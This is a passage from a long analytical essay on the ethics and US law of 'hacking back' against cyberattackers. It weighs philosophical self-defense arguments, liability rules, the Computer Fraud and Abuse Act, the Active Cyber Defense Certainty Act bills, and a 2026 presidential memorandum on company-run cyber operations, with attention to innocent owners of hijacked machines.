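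Judith Jarvis Thomson argues in "Self-Defense" (1991) that people may kill an innocent threat, such as a man who is about to fall on them and kill them, but may not kill a bystander to save themselves. In her view the falling man is about to violate the other person's right not to be killed, and it makes no difference that he isn't to blame. Michael Otsuka rejects this distinction between threats and bystanders in "Killing the Innocent in Self-Defense" (1994). He argues that the falling man didn't choose to fall and can't stop, so he is no more responsible for the danger than a bystander is. Otsuka concludes that killing him is as hard to justify as killing a bystander.

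A hijacked router is in some ways like the falling man, but its owner isn't, because the router sends the hostile traffic while the owner is asleep or at work. A closer comparison is a villain who throws somebody else's piano down the well. Thomson and Otsuka could agree that the person below may smash the piano, since a piano has no rights and the only remaining question is about its owner's property. So the owner's innocence doesn't by itself protect the machine, even if Otsuka is right about people. But the comparison only works while the machine is taking part in an attack. A server that merely stores stolen files is like a piano that has already landed, and a machine whose address the attacker forged never took part at all.

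People who depend on the machine are in a different position from its owner. Suppose a router is relaying an attack and also connects a clinic to the internet. The patients aren't threatening anyone, but shutting down the router could hurt them. Nozick calls people in this position *innocent shields*, and his example is people whom aggressors have strapped to the front of their tanks. Thomson's reason for allowing someone to kill the falling man doesn't apply to the patients, because neither they nor their bodies are about to violate anyone's rights.

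Tracing an attack is harder to justify as self-defense than stopping one. Himma (2004), in *The Ethics of Tracing Hacker Attacks through the Machines of Innocent Persons*, argues that the right to defend oneself with proportional force does not cover "invasive tracebacks", in which a victim follows an attack back to its source by trespassing on the machines it came through. One reason to agree with him is that a defender who reads the logs on a relay machine intrudes on its owner to find the attacker, but doesn't stop the attack.

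### Necessity and the duty to pay

Kerr suggested that Baker should argue from necessity, a defense that excuses some otherwise wrongful acts if they prevent a greater harm. Baker answered that such an uncertain defense would be little comfort to companies. In property disputes, however, American courts have a fairly clear rule. The classic case is *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co.*, decided by the Minnesota Supreme Court in 1910. A steamship had finished unloading at a dock in Duluth when a storm made it too dangerous to leave. The crew kept the ship tied to the dock, replacing the lines as they wore through, and the waves threw it against the dock, causing $500 in damage. The court agreed that the crew had acted prudently, but it held that the shipowner had to pay for the damage because the crew had saved the ship by letting it damage the dock.

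This looks like a good model for hacking back, because the victim may use the bystander's property to avoid a greater loss and the bystander gets compensation. But the victim of a cyberattack knows far less than the ship's crew did. The crew could see that it was a dock and roughly what the ship would do to it, and the dock's owner knew whose ship it was. A defender may know only a machine's network address, and a bystander whose router stops working may not know who disabled it.

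In *Ploof v. Putnam* (1908), the Vermont Supreme Court held that a family could sue a dock owner whose servant had untied their boat in a storm. If the same rule applied to computers, an innocent owner who found a defender on their hijacked machine would have to let the defender carry on. No sensible administrator would do that, because it is hard to tell a defender from any other intruder.

In *Targeting the innocent* (2004), Himma accepts that people may sometimes infringe an innocent person's rights to achieve a significantly greater good, but only if they have adequate reason to believe they are in such a situation. He argues that victims of hackers usually lack that reason because they can't predict what an aggressive counter-attack will do. This argument is most convincing for counter-attacks that flood a machine with traffic or send it destructive commands. A defender who copies one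 log file from a machine whose make and purpose they already know can predict the effects fairly well, and Himma makes an exception for such special knowledge.

Necessity also requires that nothing milder would work. A victim can often block an address at the firewall, or ask an internet provider to deal with a customer's hijacked computer. And the counter-attack must prevent more harm than it causes, counting everyone affected, so a company can't justify doing 100,000 dollars of damage to strangers to save itself 50,000.

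These tests are hard to apply in the middle of an attack. Maurushat's *Counterattack/Hackback* reports that the committee behind Australia's Model Criminal Code thought self-defense might cover some counter-attacks, but called the ideas of necessity and reasonable response "next to useless" as guides. The committee also thought that legislation would be premature, so companies that hacked back would have to hope that prosecutors were lenient.

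### Owners who neglected updates

Volokh asks whether it should matter that the owner was negligent in letting someone hijack the machine. There is some reason to think it should, because an owner who ignored a free update for two years could easily have prevented the attack, while the victim may be losing thousands of dollars an hour. Some philosophers think that people responsible for a threat have a weaker claim against being harmed to stop it, even if they meant no harm.

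But an out-of-date machine doesn't prove that its owner was careless. *Proposing a Self-Help Privilege* (Huang, 2014) objects to legal proposals that rely on tort liability, partly because many infections don't result from negligence. The buyers of XCPE television boxes got the malware from the manufacturer. Many routers in relay networks are so old that no update exists, and their owners may not know that manufacturers stop issuing updates. In 2003, the US Navy was late installing its patch because it was still testing the patch. A defender who sees only an old version number can't tell these owners from careless ones.

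Carelessness also comes in degrees. It would be strange for a household to lose its internet connection because someone forgot an update, or for a clinic's patients to lose their protection because its administrator was lazy. The victim may also have been hacked through an unpatched flaw, so if neglect weakened a person's claim, it would weaken the claims of many defenders too.

An owner's negligence is a better reason to reduce their compensation than to permit a counter-attack. In ordinary accident cases, courts hear both sides and often reduce the damages of an injured person who was partly at fault. An owner who ignored several warnings from the internet provider might therefore recover little. Baker points out that some states let the authorities confiscate property that criminals have used, even when its owner is innocent. But the owner can object to confiscation through a legal process,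 while a counter-attack gives them no such chance.

### Making defenders pay for the damage

Glosson proposes a right to hack back, with liability for harm to third parties. Victims could do whatever they liked to the attacker's own machine. On a machine that the attacker was only routing traffic through, victims could look around but not disrupt anything, and only if getting the owner's cooperation was impracticable. The owner of a wrongly targeted machine could sue, and the victim would then have to prove either that the owner was the attacker or that the victim had stayed within these limits. Liability would be strict, so even a careful victim would have to pay for a mistake.

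The idea comes from a 1972 article by Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed, who distinguished two ways of protecting property. Under a property rule, nobody may take or damage something without the owner's consent. Under a liability rule, people may do so if they compensate the owner. Liability rules suit car accidents because drivers can't negotiate with each other beforehand, and Glosson thinks misdirected counter-attacks are similar. The comparison slightly favors the counter-attacker, because drivers don't expect to hit anyone, while a victim who strikes the address in the log should expect to hit a bystander. Such a victim is more like the crew in Duluth, who knew that the ship was battering the dock.

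A simple calculation shows what liability changes. Let $B$ be the strike's benefit to the victim and $c$ the cost of carrying it out. Let $p$ be the chance that the machine belongs to a bystander, and $H$ the harm to the bystander if it does. A defender who is immune from lawsuits acts when

$$B > c$$

A defender who must pay for the harm will pay $pH$ on average, and so acts only when

$$B > c + pH$$

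Suppose that shutting down a server would save the victim 50,000 dollars and cost 5,000 to do. If the server belongs to a bystander, losing it would cost its owner 200,000. The immune defender always acts, because 50,000 is more than 5,000. The liable defender's choice depends on $p$:

| Chance the server is a bystander's | Liable defender's expected cost (dollars) | Liable defender acts? | Average overall result of a strike (dollars) |
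|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25,000 | yes | gain of 25,000 |
| 30% | 65,000 | no | loss of 15,000 |
| 95% | 195,000 | no | loss of 145,000 |

The strike does more good than harm on average when $p$ is below $(B - c)/H$, which here is 22.5%. The liable defender strikes only in that range, while the immune defender also strikes when $p$ is higher and the strike does more harm than good on average.

Liability also gives the defender a reason to investigate. If a $4,000 check could cut the chance of hitting a bystander from 30% to 10%, it would reduce a liable defender's expected payment by $40,000. An immune defender might skip the check because it would save them nothing.

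The result depends on what the machine is worth to its owner. If it is a home router that costs 300 dollars to replace, the expected payment even at $p = 95\%$ is 285 dollars, and the liable defender strikes. If stopping the attack means destroying 1,000 such routers, the expected payment is 285,000 dollars, and the defender doesn't strike. Both results seem about right if each household loses only the cost of a new router.

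The calculation can also make defenders too timid. Suppose the server in the 30% case is a command server, and shutting it down would save other victims another 500,000 dollars. The strike would then do 485,000 dollars more good than harm on average, but the defender would still compare 50,000 with 65,000 and leave the server alone. Facebook had its own users to protect, but the Kraken researchers had much less to gain. Glosson concedes that his proposal wouldn't have covered them anyway, because removing the malware would have meant altering bystanders' machines.

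### Where the calculation fails

The liable defender's calculation holds only if every injured owner collects. Maurushat thinks most never would. Someone hit by a counter-attack sees only an attack and wouldn't know whom to sue. The owners may also be scattered around the world, in countries whose courts the defender can ignore. If only one injured owner in 20 ever finds the defender and wins, the expected payment in the 30% case falls from 60,000 dollars to 3,000, and the defender strikes even though the strike does more harm than good.

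Glosson would set damages above the actual harm, so that awards to the few owners who win make up for the many who don't sue. To restore the original incentive in this example, a court would have to award 20 times the harm, or $4 million. Lawmakers would have to guess the right multiple, and larger awards would give defenders a stronger reason to hide. Glosson would also require defenders to identify themselves after a counter-attack, unless a law enforcement agency let them stay anonymous. That would help a company with a web address and a legal department. It is less clear how a defender would notify a household known only by an IP address, particularly if its router no longer works.

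A larger award does little to deter a defender who can't pay it. A small company with 100,000 dollars can lose only that much, whether the court awards 200,000 or 4 million. If one injured owner in 20 sues successfully, the company's expected payment in the 30% case is 1,500 dollars with either award. Glosson expects insurers to solve this problem, as they do for doctors, and to refuse cover to reckless defenders. But insurers learn who is reckless mostly from claims, so if injured owners rarely find out who hit them, insurers may consider a reckless defender low-risk for years.

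The attacker can also influence $p$. In Kerr's bankshot, the attacker chooses whose machine the victim will hit, and may pick one whose owner is likely to sue. The victim would then bear the losses from the original attack and also have to pay for the damage done by the counter-attack.

Liability would not cover some kinds of harm. Under Glosson's proposal, a defender who reads files on a relay but damages nothing owes the owner nothing, even if the files are patient records. It would also be hard to sue over a diplomatic crisis of the kind Kello describes. In comments to a journalist, reproduced in Stanford CIS's *When Companies Get Hacked, Should They Be Allowed to Hack Back?*, Patrick Lin said that it was much too early to allow hacking back, even if it isn't immoral. He wanted at least a clear process for authorizing counter-attacks or reviewing them afterward, with penalties for irresponsible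 ones. A reviewer could investigate an intrusion that no owner had noticed, but a court can't do so until somebody sues.

The hardest cases involve harm that money can't put right. Suppose a strike has a 1 in 10,000 chance of disabling a system that a patient's life depends on, and a court would award the family $10 million. That adds $1,000 to the defender's expected cost, which will rarely change the decision. *Practical Cybersecurity Ethics* (Flechais and Chalhoub, 2023) lists several known fallacies about risk, including the belief that weighing risks against benefits requires putting a price on them. It also notes that the people who decide about a risk may not be the ones who bear it.

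People accept small risks of death from strangers when they cross a road, but most of them also benefit from traffic, and drivers endanger each other about equally. A clinic's patients get little from a company's right to hack back, and they will probably never hack anyone themselves. The rule in *Vincent* let the crew damage a dock and pay for it, but nobody would read it as permission to crush a man standing there, so it doesn't help the defender here either.

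## US law and the Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act

In the United States, a cyberattack victim who breaks into a hijacked router without its owner's permission almost certainly commits a federal crime. Members of Congress have proposed several ways to change that, the most detailed being the Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act. Its sponsors wanted to let victims pursue attackers, but had to decide how to treat bystanders' machines that lay between the two.

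### Whose permission counts

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act is section 1030 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code, which covers crimes and criminal procedure. Congress passed a narrow version in 1984 and broadened it in 1986. In *Cybercrime and the Law*, a Congressional Research Service primer, Berris (2023) repeats the popular story that the law began when President Reagan watched *WarGames*, a film in which a teenager gets into the computer that controls America's nuclear weapons. That story fits Kerr's point that nobody in Congress was thinking about victims who hack back.

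One of the two offenses in the act that matter most here is intentionally accessing a computer without authorization and obtaining information from it. The offense covers any "protected computer", which includes any computer used in interstate or foreign communication, even one abroad if its use affects communication with the United States. The act defines "computer" broadly, excluding little besides typewriters and pocket calculators. If an attack on an American firm runs through a router in a dentist's office abroad and another in a house across town, the act protects both.

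The other offense is causing damage without authorization. The most serious form is intentionally damaging a protected computer by sending a program or command. This doesn't require breaking in, so it also covers floods of traffic. "Damage" means any impairment to the integrity or availability of data, a program or a system. Malware is a program, so on a literal reading even someone who deletes it from a stranger's router has damaged the router. This gave the researchers who could have cleaned up the Kraken botnet good reason to hesitate.

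Neither offense depends on whether the computer's owner has done anything wrong. A thief's own laptop is a protected computer too, and the thief's guilt doesn't authorize the victim to enter it. But if the dentist agrees, the victim may examine the dentist's router even while the attacker is using it. Liability therefore depends on the owner's consent, unless a court accepts Baker's argument that a victim's right to stolen data is a kind of authorization.

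Consent is hard to get. Even if the internet provider forwards a message, the household has to trust a stranger who wants to look inside its router. Police with a search warrant don't need consent, because the act exempts lawfully authorized work by law enforcement and intelligence agencies, but it has no such exemption for victims.

Reading files on someone else's machine usually carries up to a year in prison for a first offense, or up to five if the information is worth more than 5,000 dollars or the intruder acted for commercial advantage. Intentional damage carries up to ten years if it causes any of six listed harms, including losses of at least 5,000 dollars in a year, interference with someone's medical care, and damage to ten or more computers. A defender who permanently disables ten 300-dollar routers meets the ten-computer threshold, even though the losses are only 3,000 dollars.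 A defender who knowingly or recklessly causes a death faces up to life in prison.

The owners of those ten routers would find it much harder to sue. The act allows private lawsuits over five of the six harms, and the one it leaves out is damage to ten or more computers. Each household has lost 300 dollars, and only the government may add up losses from a related course of conduct across several computers. So the defender could face ten years in prison while none of the households could sue under this act, although they might have claims under state law. That is a problem for anyone who, like Glosson, relies on lawsuits to keep defenders careful. (A clinic is better off, because it can sue over interference with a patient's care even if the financial loss is small.)

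### Defensive measures in the 2015 act

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, the first title of the *Cybersecurity Act of 2015*, mainly protects companies that share information about threats. But it also lets a private company operate a "defensive measure" on its own systems, even if another law would otherwise forbid it. A defensive measure is an action, device, technique or other measure that "detects, prevents, or mitigates a known or suspected cybersecurity threat or security vulnerability".

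That phrase alone could describe deleting malware from a stranger's router, but the definition excludes any measure that "destroys, renders unusable, provides unauthorized access to, or substantially harms" a system whose owner hasn't consented. Because the harm must be substantial, a company could presumably run a filter that slows down a stranger's traffic. It couldn't break into the stranger's system, even harmlessly, because unauthorized access is excluded separately. A company may use defensive measures on someone else's system only with that party's written consent.

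The exclusion depends on ownership and consent, so it applies to the attacker's own machine as well as a bystander's. A booby trap that wipes the thief's computer is therefore outside the definition. It is less clear whether the definition covers a simple beacon, which operates outside the company's network.

The 2015 act is still in force, but it expires on December 11, 2026, unless Congress renews it, according to Starks (2026), in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*. Its original ten-year term ended in 2025, and since then Congress has alternated between short renewals and lapses. The House version of the annual defense bill includes a ten-year extension, but the Senate version doesn't. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security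 committee, insists on adding a provision about speech to any long-term renewal. If the act lapses, companies will lose its explicit permission to defend their own networks, and the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act will still prohibit them from hacking back.

### Beacons and a defense to prosecution

Tom Graves, a Republican congressman from Georgia, wanted the law to let victims of hacking do more to defend themselves. In 2017 he produced a discussion draft of a bill, and that October he and the Democrat Kyrsten Sinema introduced a longer version, H.R. 4036, the *Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act* (2017). In June 2019 he introduced a nearly identical bill, H.R. 3270, the *Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act* (2019). All three versions would have amended section 1030.

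The bills gave the most protection to beacons, meaning code that reports its location to the defender. Section 1030 would not have applied to a beacon that started out on the defender's computer and was copied or removed by an intruder. The beacon could not destroy data, impair the "essential operating functionality" of the attacker's system or intentionally open a backdoor into it. But it could send back information including log files, user names and malware samples, so it could collect much more than a link in a document.

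Suppose an intruder copies such a file to a hijacked server in an accountant's office, and the code sends the server's log files to the defender. That would seem to be legal under the bills. The conditions about impairment and backdoors mention only the attacker's system, so they wouldn't clearly have protected the accountant's. The accountant also couldn't have sued under section 1030, because it wouldn't have applied to the beacon.

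For anything more active, the bills offered a defense to criminal prosecution. A prosecutor could still have brought charges, and the defender would have had to argue in court that the conduct was an "active cyber defense measure". Only victims of a "persistent unauthorized intrusion" could use this defense, and the bills didn't define "persistent". A company whose website is being flooded with traffic hasn't suffered an intrusion, so the defense apparently didn't cover it.

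The bill would have let a defender enter "the computer of the attacker" only to gather information. The defender could do this to identify the criminal for the authorities, to disrupt continuing activity against the defender's own network, or to monitor the attacker and learn how to prevent future intrusions. It is unclear how much disruption the bill would have allowed, since the defender could enter only to gather information.

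### Intermediary computers and excluded conduct

The bills called a relay an "intermediary computer", defined as one that is not under the attacker's "ownership or primary control" but has been used to launch the attack or hide its origin. The draft left out "primary", which would have been a serious mistake. An attacker who can run any program on a hijacked router does control it, so a defender could have argued that the router wasn't an intermediary computer. Adding "primary" helps a household that still uses its router every day, but it helps less with an old server that its owner has forgotten and only the attacker uses.

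Between the draft and the October bill, Graves also changed the list of conduct that the defense would not cover:

| Conduct or rule | 2017 draft | Bills of October 2017 and June 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Destroying other people's data on someone else's computer | excluded | excluded if intentional |
| Physical injury or financial loss | excluded | excluded if reckless and of a kind listed in section 1030 |
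| Threat to public health or safety | excluded | excluded |
| Going beyond the reconnaissance needed on an intermediary computer | excluded | excluded if intentional |
| Intrusive or remote access to an intermediary's computer | not mentioned | excluded if intentional |
| Lasting disruption of someone's internet connection | not mentioned | excluded if intentional and the damage is of a kind listed in section 1030 |
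| Affecting government or national security computers | not mentioned | excluded |
| Notice to the FBI | required | required, and the FBI must acknowledge it first |
| Lawsuits by people whom a measure targets | not mentioned | explicitly preserved |

The later bills protected bystanders better in one way, by excluding access to their computers from the defense. But they also added the word "intentionally" to several exclusions, which matters most when a defender makes a mistake. If a company breaks into a server that it sincerely believes is the attacker's and finds that it belongs to a florist, the exclusion may not apply, because the company didn't mean to enter an intermediary's computer. A prosecutor could answer that the defense only ever covered the attacker's computer, not the florist's. That is probably the better reading, but the wording could still give a company an argument even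 if it had avoided checking carefully who owned the server.

Before acting, a defender had to send an FBI task force a notice describing the breach, the intended target, and the steps planned to preserve evidence and protect intermediary computers. The defender then had to wait for the FBI to confirm receipt. This confirmation wasn't an approval, and the bills set no deadline for it. The attacker could easily go offline while the defender waited.

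Defenders could have asked the FBI for an opinion on their plans under a two-year pilot program, but the FBI could have decided which requests to handle first. The Justice Department would also have had to report each year how many notices defenders had filed. These counts would have been better evidence of how common hacking back is than a poll at a security conference, though they would have covered only people willing to tell the FBI.

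The bills' defense covered only criminal charges under section 1030. They stated that a "United States person or entity" could still sue over a measure that targeted it. They didn't mention foreign owners, who could probably have sued anyway, because section 1030 gives that right to "any person". But the existing thresholds for suing would have remained, so a household with a ruined 300-dollar router would have been no better off. The bills also gave no protection from foreign law, and only advised defenders to use "extreme caution" about it.

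The "exclusion from prosecution" was to expire two years after the bill became law. It isn't clear whether the exception for beacons would have expired with it.

### An intruder who uses only hijacked routers

If the engineering firm's intruder kept returning, always through hijacked routers, the last of them in the house across town, the October 2017 bill would let the firm examine that router from the outside. The firm could find out which provider holds the address, and perhaps learn from the router's replies that it is an old model with known flaws. Much of this is probably legal already.

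To find the next relay, the firm has to access the router and look at its connections or logs. The defense didn't cover this, because the router isn't the attacker's computer and the bill explicitly excluded remote access to an intermediary's computer. Without that access, the firm would never learn the address of the dentist's router or the attacker's address. It also couldn't stop the relay program, delete the malware or install a patch. Flooding the router with traffic requires no access, so it wouldn't have met the bill's definition of an active cyber defense measure.

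The bill's wording on intermediary computers is a little confusing. It excludes conduct that goes beyond necessary reconnaissance on them, which implies that some reconnaissance is allowed. But it also excludes remote access, which leaves a defender hardly anything to do there except look from outside. So the bill wouldn't have let a defender do anything beyond reconnaissance on a hijacked router, and the reconnaissance it allowed wouldn't have found the attacker.

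The firm might still have got around the routers. If the intruder stole a document with a beacon in it and opened it on their own computer, the beacon could report that computer's address, and the firm could then try to enter the computer directly. This fails if the intruder opens the document offline. If the beacon's report travels through another relay, the firm gets only the address of another router.

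Baker's idea of exploiting flaws in the intruder's remote-control tools might also have worked. The routers would relay the firm's attack like any other traffic, and a court might not count that as accessing the routers. But the firm would need a suitable flaw, an intruder who was online and a prompt reply from the FBI.

The bill would have been most useful against intruders who worked from their own machines or from rented servers. A rented server belongs to a cloud company but is arguably under the attacker's primary control, so it wouldn't count as an intermediary computer. Many command servers are rented, but a victim who sees only the last relay usually doesn't know where the command server is.

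The bill protected bystanders with limits that removed most of its usefulness, and some well-known hack-backs would have failed its tests. The defense wouldn't have covered Cliff Stoll, because MITRE was another victim, and it would have covered Shawn Carpenter only if the South Korean server belonged to the attackers. The Kraken researchers would also have failed the tests if they had removed malware from strangers' computers, because they would have destroyed data that wasn't theirs on machines they weren't allowed to enter.

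The draft would have been more useful and more dangerous. It had no separate exclusion for remote access, and its looser definition could have let a defender treat a hijacked router as the attacker's computer. The defender might then have traced the attack from a home router to a dentist's computer to a rented server, reading the logs on each. Each owner would have had a second intruder in their machine, and the only official check would have been a notice to the FBI, which didn't have to respond.

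### Sponsors, critics and the end of the bills

The sponsors complained mainly that the police catch so few attackers. The 2017 bill noted that the Justice Department had prosecuted only 153 computer fraud cases in 2015, and the 2019 bill put the number for 2017 at 165. Both numbers are tiny compared with the 800,944 reports of cybercrime that, according to Berris, the FBI's complaint center received in 2022, though those reports cover every kind of online crime. It is unclear whether the bills would have helped. They would have given investigators more information about suspects, but many suspects live in countries that won't extradite them.

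Graves told The Washington Times (2019) that technology had outpaced public policy and that companies should feel able to take a more active approach. He and his new cosponsor, Josh Gottheimer, said the bill would let victims identify attackers, disrupt attacks without damaging other people's computers, and "retrieve and destroy stolen files". The bill's exclusion for destroying data applied only to data that didn't belong to the victim. But victims still weren't allowed to enter a hijacked server to get their stolen files, so the sponsors' description overstated what the bill allowed.

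Critics mostly worried that the bill would do too much. Admiral Michael Rogers, who then led the National Security Agency, told Congress he was wary of putting more gunfighters on the street in the Wild West. The bill also did little about Kerr's bankshot, in which an attacker tricks a victim into striking another company. The exclusions would have made the strike illegal if the victim recognized the company as an intermediary, but the trick depends on the victim not recognizing this.

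Neither bill became law, and Section 1030 still has none of the subsections they would have added. The 2017 bill went to the House Judiciary Committee and, as The Washington Times put it, "failed to gain steam". The 2019 bill had 15 cosponsors, six more than the 2017 bill, and went to the same committee.

### Proposals since 2021

In 2021, after a ransomware attack shut down the Colonial Pipeline, Senators Steve Daines and Sheldon Whitehouse proposed the *Study on Cyber-Attack Response Options Act*. The bill would have given the Department of Homeland Security 180 days to report on whether companies should be able to take "proportional actions" after a breach. The department would also have recommended which agency could authorize such actions, which companies could take them, what safeguards they needed, and how certain they had to be of the attacker's identity.

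Attribution is an odd thing to single out, since a company can be certain that a particular Russian group attacked it and still be about to hit a hijacked router that belongs to a dentist. A good study would presumably have covered bystanders under "safeguards", but the bill didn't mention them. It never left committee, and LegiScan's *Comments* page lists it as dead. In an article about the bill, SecurityWeek (2021) suggested that the idea of hacking back will probably never go away, because Americans see it as self-defense.

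More recent bills rely on letters of marque, the licenses that governments once gave private ships to attack and rob enemy vessels. The US Constitution still lets Congress grant them. In August 2025 Representative David Schweikert introduced the *Scam Farms Marque and Reprisal Authorization Act of 2025*. It would let the president commission "privately armed and equipped persons" to seize people and property abroad that the president determines belong to a criminal enterprise involved in cybercrime. The enterprise can be a foreign government. License holders would have to post a bond.

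Schweikert's bill has no rule about hijacked machines. It allows the seizure of a criminal's property, which doesn't include a bystander's router, but it doesn't require anyone to check who owns the router or to compensate the owner after a mistake. Uren (2025), in *America Wants to Hack the Planet*, predicted that the bill wouldn't pass in its current form, though he liked the idea of using private hackers in some circumstances. PolicySoup's *H.R. 4988 (119th) Legislative Design* lists the bill as still with the House Foreign Affairs Committee.

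In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee took a more cautious approach in its annual defense bill. Breaking Defense's *SASC advances provision to allow contractor cyber operations* (2026) describes a pilot program that would let contractors break into foreign systems under US Cyber Command's direction, but not disrupt or damage them. Supporters think the country needs the extra people to compete with China. Gary Brown, a former legal counsel to the command, warned that contractors who used their own equipment could become legitimate military targets, and that the program might weaken the protection of civilian infrastructure that the US has long argued for. The House and Senate still had to agree on a common text.

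Senator Mike Lee's *Cyber Letters of Marque and Reprisal Act*, introduced in July 2026, goes much further. It would let the president license private hackers to disrupt or destroy systems "belonging or affiliated with" foreign groups on a public list. A hijacked router doesn't belong to such a group, but a license holder might argue that it is affiliated with one. License holders could not knowingly act against Americans, but this would protect an American household with a hijacked router only if they knew the router was there. Innocent owners abroad would not have even that protection.

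Lee's bill also takes the opposite approach to liability from Graves's. Nobody could sue a license holder over anything the license expressly authorizes. A holder who broke the license's terms could lose a bond, but the bill does not direct that money to injured owners. In his office's announcement, *Lee Bill Authorizes American Hackers to Fight Foreign Cyberattacks* (2026), Lee promised that the hackers would be "splitting the profits with the federal government". They would therefore earn more by seizing more, and would rarely have to pay for harm to bystanders. By September the bill was making no progress, according to *Missed the Marque* (Hardy, 2026), and the White House had already issued a memorandum that relies instead on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act's exception for law enforcement.

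## The US programme of August 2026 for company-run cyber operations

President Trump signed the memorandum *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* on August 12, 2026. It sets up a program in which vetted American companies may break into computers that foreign criminal groups use, to spy on the groups or disrupt them. Federal officials have to approve each operation and stay in control of it. A hacked company still can't strike back on its own, but it can pass what it knows to a company in the program, which can then propose an operation against the attackers.

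The administration had suggested the idea in March, when it promised in its cyber strategy to "unleash the private sector by creating incentives to identify and disrupt adversary networks", according to the law firm Paul, Weiss. Executive Order 14390, signed on March 6, required officials to review their tools against foreign cybercrime groups and to write an action plan naming the groups behind scam centers, according to The Paypers, a trade publication.

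The case for doing something new is fairly strong. American consumers reported losing more than $20.8 billion to cyber-enabled crime in 2025, according to the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Expands Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime*. Even Ivezic (2026), one of the program's harshest critics, accepts that the usual methods are failing. In *The White House Authorized Private Hack-Back*, he draws on 11 years of running a firm that tested governments' defenses and talked them out of similar programs. He writes that some foreign governments ignore American requests for legal help for years, while others respond by warning the suspect.

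### One operation from proposal to report

Suppose a ransomware gang controls its malware from a dental practice's web server in the Netherlands without the practice knowing (the example is Ivezic's). An American security company finds the server and wants to shut down the gang's software on it.

The company first needs a contract with the Justice Department or the Department of Homeland Security, which will vet its skills, staff and premises. It can get information about the gang from other businesses through commercial agreements, and from federal, state and local agencies. It then fills in a standard template that identifies the target and describes the operation, and sends it to the National Coordination Center. President Trump created the center in 2025 through an executive order on immigration enforcement.

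Officials check that the operation won't interfere with another agency's work, such as watching the same server. If the operation is directed at an American, or raises questions of constitutional, federal or international law, the Justice Department reviews it, and someone has to get any authorization it needs, for example from a judge. Two executive directors, one from each department, coordinate, review the package and give the company written approval and direction. It is slightly unclear whether both have to sign, because another clause lets each director approve operations by their own department's personnel.

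The company may act only after that, on the government's behalf and under its supervision. It must keep the center informed and notify it immediately if it believes the operation may kill or seriously injure someone. Officials decide at least once a year whether the company can stay in the program.

These checks partly answer the old objection that hacking back spoils police investigations, but they also take time. At an event summarized in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Inside the Presidential Memorandum on Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026), the institute's Nicholas Leiserson said he wanted more operations but didn't want a company to ruin a case just before an indictment, and he didn't see how the program would achieve both.

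Ivezic worries that the review will become a formality. The memorandum requires the directors to review every package, but it also tells the center to automate parts of the program where appropriate. If 20 companies each sent five packages a week, each director would need 50 hours a week to spend half an hour on every package. Under that pressure, the directors might still check that a server is sending orders to malware, but they would be less likely to find out who else depends on it, which usually takes longer.

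### What companies may do

The memorandum allows two types of operation. A *cyber surveillance operation* involves entering a system without permission from its owner or operator, mainly to collect information without the target noticing. A *cyber effects operation* results in the "manipulation, disruption, denial, degradation, or destruction" of computer systems, networks, data or the infrastructure that computers control. The definition covers everything from stopping one process to making a device unusable, and the memorandum contains no instruction to try milder measures first.

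The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits entering a computer without authorization, and the memorandum promises to comply with that act. Ivezic explains that the memorandum doesn't contradict itself, because it describes the program as part of lawful operations by federal law enforcement, in nearly the same words as the act's exemption for such work. Leonard Bailey, a former head of the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, told the Institute for Security and Technology event that the memorandum creates no new authorities, so each operation has to rest on powers the government already has. It is much less clear which existing power lets the government destroy a server abroad, or whether an exemption for agencies also covers a contractor who does it for them, and the memorandum doesn't explain either point.

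The directors may not approve an operation that would produce a *critical outcome*. An operation does so if it is likely to cause death or serious injury, or to amount to a use of force or an armed attack under international law. The text doesn't state whether anyone more senior could approve such an operation.

The word "likely" limits the protection for bystanders. The directors couldn't let a company wipe a server that keeps patients' ventilators running, but they could probably approve the clean-up command with a 10% chance of taking at least one clinic offline, because it is unlikely to injure anyone. Destroying 1,000 household routers isn't a critical outcome either, whatever it costs the owners. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Expanding Cyber Capabilities Against Transnational Crime* points out that the memorandum doesn't explain how officials will assess these lesser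 harms, including outages at shared cloud services and damage to organizations uninvolved in the crime.

### Choosing targets by culprit

The programme targets "cyber-enabled transnational criminal organizations". The term covers any foreign group that commits cyber-enabled crime against the US government, Americans or American interests, unless the group is part of a foreign government or "wholly operated under a foreign government's direction". Officials are to assume a group is not governmental unless they have clear intelligence that it is.

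In *The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime*, Nikita Shah and Emily Harding of CSIS, a Washington think tank, read this as a ban on targeting state-associated groups. The word "wholly" makes the ban much narrower than that. Ivezic's example is i-Soon, a Chinese contractor whose employees the Justice Department indicted in 2025. It hacked for two Chinese ministries but also on its own initiative, selling access to the inboxes it broke into, so it would be a permitted target.

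The operating procedures must ensure that operations target only these criminal groups, but a group's tools may be on somebody else's machine. A strict reading would put the dental practice's server off limits, because the practice is not a criminal organization. That would protect bystanders well, but it would also exempt most relays and many command servers, so officials are unlikely to read the rule that way. On a looser reading, an operation against the server targets the gang, because the gang is using it. The definition of surveillance fits this reading better, since it covers entry without the owner's permission and doesn't require the owner to be a criminal. Graves's bill had a separate category for intermediary computers, with rules about what defenders could do to them, but the memorandum has no such category.

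Choosing targets by culprit also means that officials can't act as soon as they have located the machines that control a botnet. They need to know which group is behind it and whether a government wholly directs that group, which CSIS warns could take months. If a gang and a foreign spy agency use the same hijacked routers, the routers are presumably fair game because of the gang. If only the spy agency uses them, the program can't touch them, even though the owners are the same people and would suffer the same harm from a botched operation. (An AI acting on its own would hardly count as a "foreign group" at all.)

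Identifying the culprit is useful for arresting people or seizing their money, but even then it is odd to rely on companies to do it. Jason Kikta of the security company Automox told the Institute for Security and Technology event that it was "farcical" to think companies would be better at attribution than the National Security Agency.

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law asks how confident officials must be that a target is what it appears to be, and what they will do when legitimate users share it. Both questions could be answered in the operating procedures, which must include a standard method for identifying targets. A good method would include checking who owns the machine and what would stop working without it, as well as which gang is using it.

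### American owners and foreign owners

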